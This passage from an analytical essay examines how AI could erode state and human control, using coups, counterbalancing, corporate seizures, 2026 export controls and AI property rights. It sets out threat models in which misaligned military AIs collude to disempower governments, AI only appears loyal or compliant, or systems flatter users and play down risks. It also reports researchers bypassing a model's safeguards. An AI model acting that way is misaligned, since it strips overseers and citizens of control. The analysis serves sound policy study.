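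Cotra would rather require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that no company could keep a private advantage, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Outsiders would have to verify both. She also considers trying to keep several companies level, but fears that a closer race would leave them less time to make their systems safe.

### Machines that stop obeying

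A misaligned AI that ran an army could have coercive power without sharing it with any human. Cotra raises the possibility that the systems running the American and Chinese militaries might both be severely misaligned, because companies are likely to train them in similar ways. The two systems might then cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed.

In this scenario, governments would give the AI control of weapons because they feared each other, so it would not need to convert wealth into force. This could happen even in a country where humans still ran the whole economy. The scenario therefore supports premise 4 without relying on premise 1. But it requires two rival governments to automate most of their forces, and testers on both sides to miss the same kind of fault.

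The machines could also do serious harm by refusing to act. An army that refused to move could not arrest a minister, but it would leave the country undefended. As with the port, the damage would depend on how soon people could take over. A country that had disbanded its infantry would need years to recruit and train a new one.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson asks how heads of state and the leaders of AI companies would lose power if AI systems are aligned with the people who direct them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push everyone into handing over control. Davidson replies that only a few dozen people would run the leading states and companies, and that they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. If they were, he argues, they would have strong reason to agree on limits. He guesses that humans losing power altogether, despite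 solving alignment, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

The ratio comes from notes that Davidson describes as very rough, but the objection is good. A ruler with obedient robots has more power than a ruler with wavering generals, so automated force does not by itself take power from humans as a group, though it does take power from soldiers and from the citizens they might have refused to shoot. Davidson accepts that soldiers and citizens would lose power, and regards concentration of power as a serious risk.

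His objection holds only if the AI is really aligned, and a ruler might not be able to tell whether it is. Forethought considers a leader who stages a coup with AI that only appears loyal. The coup might succeed until the AI took power from the leader.

### Rival armies and rival suppliers

Rulers who distrust their armies often create a second force outside the army's command, such as a presidential guard or militarised police. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Governments could try something similar with AI. Forethought recommends that they buy military AI from several providers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

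The political scientist Erica De Bruin has tested how well counterbalancing works with human forces. Her *6+1 Questions* (2021) describes a dataset of the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, drawn from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and other sources. Coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had counterbalanced. But her earlier article *Preventing Coups d'état* found that these rulers did not face fewer attempts, and that creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. She attributes the increase to resentment among the regular soldiers. A rival force also made an attempted coup more likely to turn into a civil war.

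Coup attempts may have risen after rulers created new forces because those rulers already expected a coup, a possibility De Bruin acknowledges she cannot rule out, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. The type of force also seems to matter. Attempts became more likely after rulers set up militias or intelligence services, but there was no clear effect for presidential guards or militarised police.

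De Bruin also examined 16 coup attempts in detail, 12 of which failed. Rival forces helped stop coups more by giving some soldiers a reason to resist than by making it hard for plotters to coordinate. Members of a presidential guard, for example, can expect a new regime to demote or disband them, so they have jobs and privileges to fight for.

An AI system from a second supplier would have no such reason to resist a coup. Its developer might lose a contract afterward, but military AI should not fight to protect its developer's contracts. The system would resist only if someone had trained it to oppose unlawful seizures of power. Training it to do nothing when the law is unclear would help little, because a small part of an army can carry out a coup if the rest stands aside, as Davidson told Filan.

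Buying from several suppliers would protect a state best against a single company with a hidden loyalty in its product, since the other companies would have to be in on the secret or fail to notice it. It would protect less well against misalignment if the suppliers all trained their models in similar ways, and it would offer almost no protection against a president whom every supplier's machines obeyed. In De Bruin's cases, counterbalancing usually protected the ruler from the army, and she says her book deals with traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has. A leader who already holds office and wants to stay there unlawfully might welcome a second force.

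Resentment should be less of a problem, because machines have no careers that a new rival could threaten. But the risk of civil war might remain. If two companies had trained their robots to defend the lawful government, and the two groups of robots disagreed about which government that was, they could fight each other.

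## Whether a state can take control back

A state may still be able to take assets from a firm that can sway elections or disrupt an army, unless premise 5 holds and states act too late. To reverse a loss of control, a government needs the legal power to intervene, the means to do it, and the ability to withstand the consequences. The means include someone who can run the asset afterwards, and the cabinet in the port example might not have had anyone who could.

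Legal power is usually the easiest to get, because governments can change or stretch the law. Governments that have confronted very rich owners differed much more in what they could run and afford than in their legal power.

### Yukos

In 2003 Yukos was one of Russia's two largest oil companies, and its main shareholder, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was the richest man in the country. He financed opposition parties, and the company's allies in parliament had helped block higher taxes on oil. His money had bought him political influence, which is consistent with premise 3. But that influence did not stop armed officers from arresting him on his plane at a Siberian airport in October 2003.

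The tax authorities then claimed more than $20 billion in back taxes and penalties, which Yukos could not pay. In December 2004 the state auctioned Yukos's main production unit, which pumped about 60% of its oil. A previously unknown company bought the unit for $9.35 billion, and within days the state oil company Rosneft bought the buyer. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and Rosneft acquired most of what was left. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison.

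Rosneft had little difficulty running the oilfields because it was already an oil company and the engineers stayed in their jobs. It is harder to judge how much the takeover hurt Russia. Russian shares fell by about 10% on the first trading day after the arrest, but foreign investors soon came back. In July 2006 Rosneft sold more than $10 billion of its own shares in London and Moscow, with the former Yukos fields among its main assets. Oil prices had roughly doubled since the arrest, so Russia could withstand losing some of investors' trust. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague awarded the former majority shareholders of Yukos $50 billion. Russia lost its last appeal in the Dutch courts in 2025 but has not paid.

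### Ant Group

China's government took control of Ant Group without taking many of its shares. Ant runs Alipay, a payment service with about a billion users, and in November 2020 it was about to sell shares worth more than $34 billion, in what would have been the largest flotation ever. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech accusing Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops and criticising the country's financial regulation. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the flotation the next day, two days before trading was due to start.

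Over the next three years, the regulators made Ant reorganise as a financial holding company, which put it under the central bank's supervision, and fined it nearly $1 billion. Ma's share of the votes fell from more than 50% to about 6%. In 2023 Ant offered to buy back some of its shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, a quarter of its value before the flotation failed.

Investors in other Chinese technology companies also lost heavily, partly because the government was disciplining those companies too. The cost to the economy is uncertain, because the pandemic and a collapse in the property market came at the same time. The government evidently thought it was significant, since it later tried to reassure entrepreneurs and President Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with business leaders in February 2025.

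Alipay kept working throughout. The state did not need to know how to run it, because it could give orders to managers who knew how and lived in China. Such orders would also work on a company whose AI systems obeyed its managers, but they would work less well if a misaligned system ran the payments and only appeared to comply.

### The oil nationalisations

Governments that took over foreign oil companies had to find people who could run the fields. Iran faced this problem in 1951, when it nationalised its British-owned oil industry. The British technicians left, the large oil companies refused to buy the oil, and production fell from more than 600,000 barrels a day to almost nothing. In 1953 Britain and the United States helped overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh.

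Twenty years later, governments did much better. Libya and Iraq nationalised foreign companies' holdings in the early 1970s, and Venezuela took over its whole oil industry in 1976. Saudi Arabia bought Aramco, which American companies owned, in stages between 1973 and 1980. These states took the oil in the ground as well as the wells, and with it most of the profit. Venezuela paid about $1 billion in compensation, far less than the oil was worth. Oil was scarce enough that few buyers could sustain a boycott like the one against Iran.

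The governments also had more people who could do the work. Venezuelans already held most of the jobs in their country's industry, and the state paid the former owners for technical help. Saudi Arabia kept Aramco's American staff while it trained its own, and the company did not have a Saudi president until 1984.

But a government could own the wells and still be unable to run them. In December 2002 much of the staff of Venezuela's state oil company joined a strike against President Hugo Chávez, and production collapsed. Chávez dismissed about 18,000 people and eventually restored much of the output, but the company had lost many of its most experienced engineers.

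If an AI system runs an industry, a government that takes over the industry may find few human engineers to keep on. It could install another AI system instead. This would be faster than training Saudis was, but it would work only if the second system could do the job and did not share the first one's faults.

### The export controls of June 2026

The United States has already made an AI company withdraw its best products. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to defend computer networks.

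Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The deadline was 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

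The government acted after Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made the model find flaws in software. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was and who was being unreasonable. David Sacks, a former chief White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. An official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the controls a last resort after hours of begging. Anthropic replies in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one attack Fable had demonstrated.

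Anthropic and the government settled the dispute within three weeks. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos again. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power to test them.

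The government's legal power was doubtful. Export rules cover technology that crosses a border or reaches a foreigner, but a customer who uses Fable online never receives the model itself. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal basis plausible on its face, but notes that the rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the rules to such use. An essay for the Harvard Law Review also describes the rules as an awkward fit. Anthropic complied without going to court, so the government did not have to defend its reading of the rules against the company. Legion, a legal technology firm whose Canadian staff lost access, sued.

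The recall worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and obeyed the letter. A government could not recall a model this way if the developer had published its weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, though he thinks controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

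The disruption was small mainly because the models were three days old. Customers who lost Fable could go back to what they had used the week before, and no bank had yet replaced its staff with it. The episode is therefore good evidence that a state can stop a company from selling a new model, but weak evidence that it could remove one that an economy had depended on for ten years.

### Whether this is licensing

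Ten days before the controls, President Trump had signed an executive order that let developers show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated expressly that it did not create a mandatory licence. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the controls as exactly the compulsory approval that the order had ruled out, with even less process.

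OpenAI's next release strengthened that view. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, about 20 according to The Next Web (2026). In July the administration approved a wider release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic cannot treat such a request as voluntary.

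The administration argues that the order imposes no duty and that Anthropic was a special case. Digital Today relays a report that the White House had no plan to put the same controls on other companies. That would make the system less like licensing, but it would also let officials decide company by company whom to restrict. The administration completed its framework for reviewing models in August and kept it secret, so companies and the public can't check how officials decide. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit to obtain information about the framework.

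"Licensing" seems a fair word for what happened to GPT-5.6, since OpenAI waited for approval before selling the model widely. The word is less accurate for a settled system, which would have published standards and a way to appeal. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The dispute matters for premise 5 because a government that can stop AI companies also has power over anyone who depends on them. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other party's. Voters would then have lost some control of the state even though the state still controlled the AI company.

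### What could stop a government from acting

States may hesitate to restrict AI because their rivals will not do the same. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the US restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese ones. In Axios's *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology industry source says foreign customers would be less willing to commit to American AI if Washington could switch it off.

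This pressure did not prevent the controls in June, though it may have shortened them. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American industry. The pressure would be greater if the government wanted to restrict every company for years, because the country would then have no other advanced model to use.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson bases his hope that leading states would agree on limits partly on a comparison with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by breaking an agreement once but loses if the other then stops cooperating too. Suppose each state gets 3 points a year if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 5 that year, and after that both race for good. If p is the chance each year that the rivalry continues for another year, holding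 back is at least as good as racing when

3 / (1 − p) ≥ 5 + p / (1 − p),

which is true when p is at least one half. With these invented payoffs, two rivals who expect to face each other for decades can keep an agreement. But if one year of racing could give a state a permanent lead, the other could not punish it afterwards, and the agreement would be much harder to keep. Each state also has to be able to detect cheating, and a secret improvement in software is harder to detect than a new data centre.

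Stopping a service that everyone uses would also cause harm, which makes it harder for a state to take control back. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes outages that disrupted email, air travel and banking in the autumn of 2026, and reports renewed calls for AI kill switches. If an AI system ran those services, using the kill switch would also cause an outage.

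In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass shutdown powers before the new members take their seats in January (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Frazier and Klaassen object that lawmakers have not made clear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off, or when that would be justified (*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, 2026). The bill would help provide the means to intervene, but a state would also need spare systems and people who can do the work by hand to cope with a shutdown.

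People may lose the skills they would need to take control back. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this among experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Still, these doctors had used AI for only a few months and kept doing colonoscopies themselves. People who stopped doing a job altogether would probably lose more skill.

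Officials may also depend on AI, or on AI companies, to know whether they need to act. In June the warning about Fable came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers. The government also had its own testers, at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic reports that they tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Their assessment would have been much less reliable if they had relied on Claude to examine Claude.

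### Whether a slow process leaves time

Davidson's reply to most of these worries is that gradual disempowerment would give people years to study the problem as it developed, with far better AI to help them. A coup or a sudden AI takeover, by contrast, might be obvious only when it was too late to resist. If everyone was gradually losing power, everyone would also have a strong reason to stop it. He concludes that most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

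This is a good reply to anyone who thinks governments would fail to notice. People understood little about AI's effects on jobs or elections before those effects appeared, and laws written too early often regulate the wrong thing. The Saudi takeover of Aramco also shows that a government that waits can use the time to learn how to run an industry before taking full control.

But the reply assumes that governments will be about as able to act later as they are now. Suppose a country's banks could return to running payments without AI as long as they still had 40% of the staff who once did it. (All the figures are invented.) If a quarter of the remaining staff leave each year and the banks replace none of them, the share left after t years is

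0.75^t,

or 42% after three years and 32% after four. If regulators need six years to establish that the AI is diverting money, only 18% of the staff will remain, and the banks will no longer be able to go back. Six years of warning would have been worth only three. If just 10% of the staff leave each year, 53% remain after six years and the regulators are in time.

So slowness helps only if evidence of harm accumulates faster than the means of response disappear. Wider use of AI speeds up both. It produces more evidence, but it also leads firms to lay off the people who could take over from the AI, and it makes a shutdown more expensive. A government could preserve its means of response by paying for manual drills and reserve staff, but it would have to start before the need was clear, when the spending is hardest to defend.

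Better AI could make up for some of the lost staff, as Davidson expects, if the state could trust it. He gives a reason to doubt that in his strongest version of the opposing case, where people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Truthful systems are still on sale, but most people take their warnings as an insult and deny that those systems are any more truthful, so society has plenty of time and evidence but doesn't use them. Davidson finds such a world possible but not very likely.

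### Assadi's argument about trust

A government may also leave AI-run wealth alone because seizing it would frighten other property owners. Guive Assadi, who works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, applies similar reasoning to AI systems in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi proposes letting them earn wages and own property, so that they would have something to lose if they robbed humans and thereby destroyed the legal system.

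Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property the federal government does not own is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because every other owner would wonder who was next. People who expect to lose what they earn have less reason to work or invest, so the 49 states would find less to buy with their money.

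He also points to Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and seized the peasants' grain between 1918 and 1921. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, which must account for some of the decline.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that property rights are useful because they encourage productive people to work. If humans produced nothing, AI systems could rob them and still respect the property of everyone who did useful work. He adds that other Americans can easily imagine being in Alaskans' place because they are much alike, whereas an AI might see little resemblance between itself and a human. Assadi answers that better AIs may one day make each AI obsolete too. An AI with savings would then be in the same position as the humans, and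 would regret having helped to establish that those who produce nothing lose their property.

That answer is ingenious, but it works only if AI systems keep improving and old ones care what happens to them afterwards. Filan suggests that developers might upgrade an old AI, which would then have nothing to fear. Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI becomes powerful enough to do without the others, or if AI systems can coordinate so well that they don't need property rights among themselves. He thinks AI will probably advance slowly enough to avoid this, and puts the chance of a sudden explosion in AI's abilities at 5–10%.

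The modern cases raise a further problem because they show that whoever seizes property can limit the alarm among other owners. Russia destroyed one oil company and, two years later, sold shares in another. China badly frightened its technology investors, but people continued to work and trade. Oil companies kept buying oil from the governments that had nationalised their fields. Assadi's argument concerns taking everything from a whole group, whereas these governments chose their targets and gave reasons that let most other owners feel safe. AI systems that took only from humans might reassure one another in the same way.

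The same reasoning applies when a state considers seizing the wealth that AI systems manage. It is close to structural power, since the government fears what other investors will do. Suppose a government could seize $100 billion of assets, and the frightened investors would then cost it $10 billion a year for ever. If it values future money at a discount of 5% a year, the loss is worth

$10 billion / 0.05 = $200 billion,

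so the seizure is a bad bargain. But if the government has its own AI systems that can do most of what those investors did, the loss might be only $2 billion a year, which is worth $40 billion, and the seizure pays. Human wealth would lose its protection from AI systems in the same way, once they could get everything they wanted without trading with anyone who might take fright. Trust therefore protects property best while the possible taker still needs other people, and the argument about AI is largely about what happens when it doesn't.

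As long as AI systems cannot legally own property, a state can also act against a misaligned one without frightening investors. If the system has diverted assets from its owners, a court that returns them is enforcing property rights, which should reassure other owners. Assadi's proposal would remove this advantage for whatever an AI had earned lawfully. The AI would have less reason to rebel, but a government that later wanted to reduce the AI's power would have to expropriate a legal owner, and other AIs with savings might conclude that their own property was at risk.
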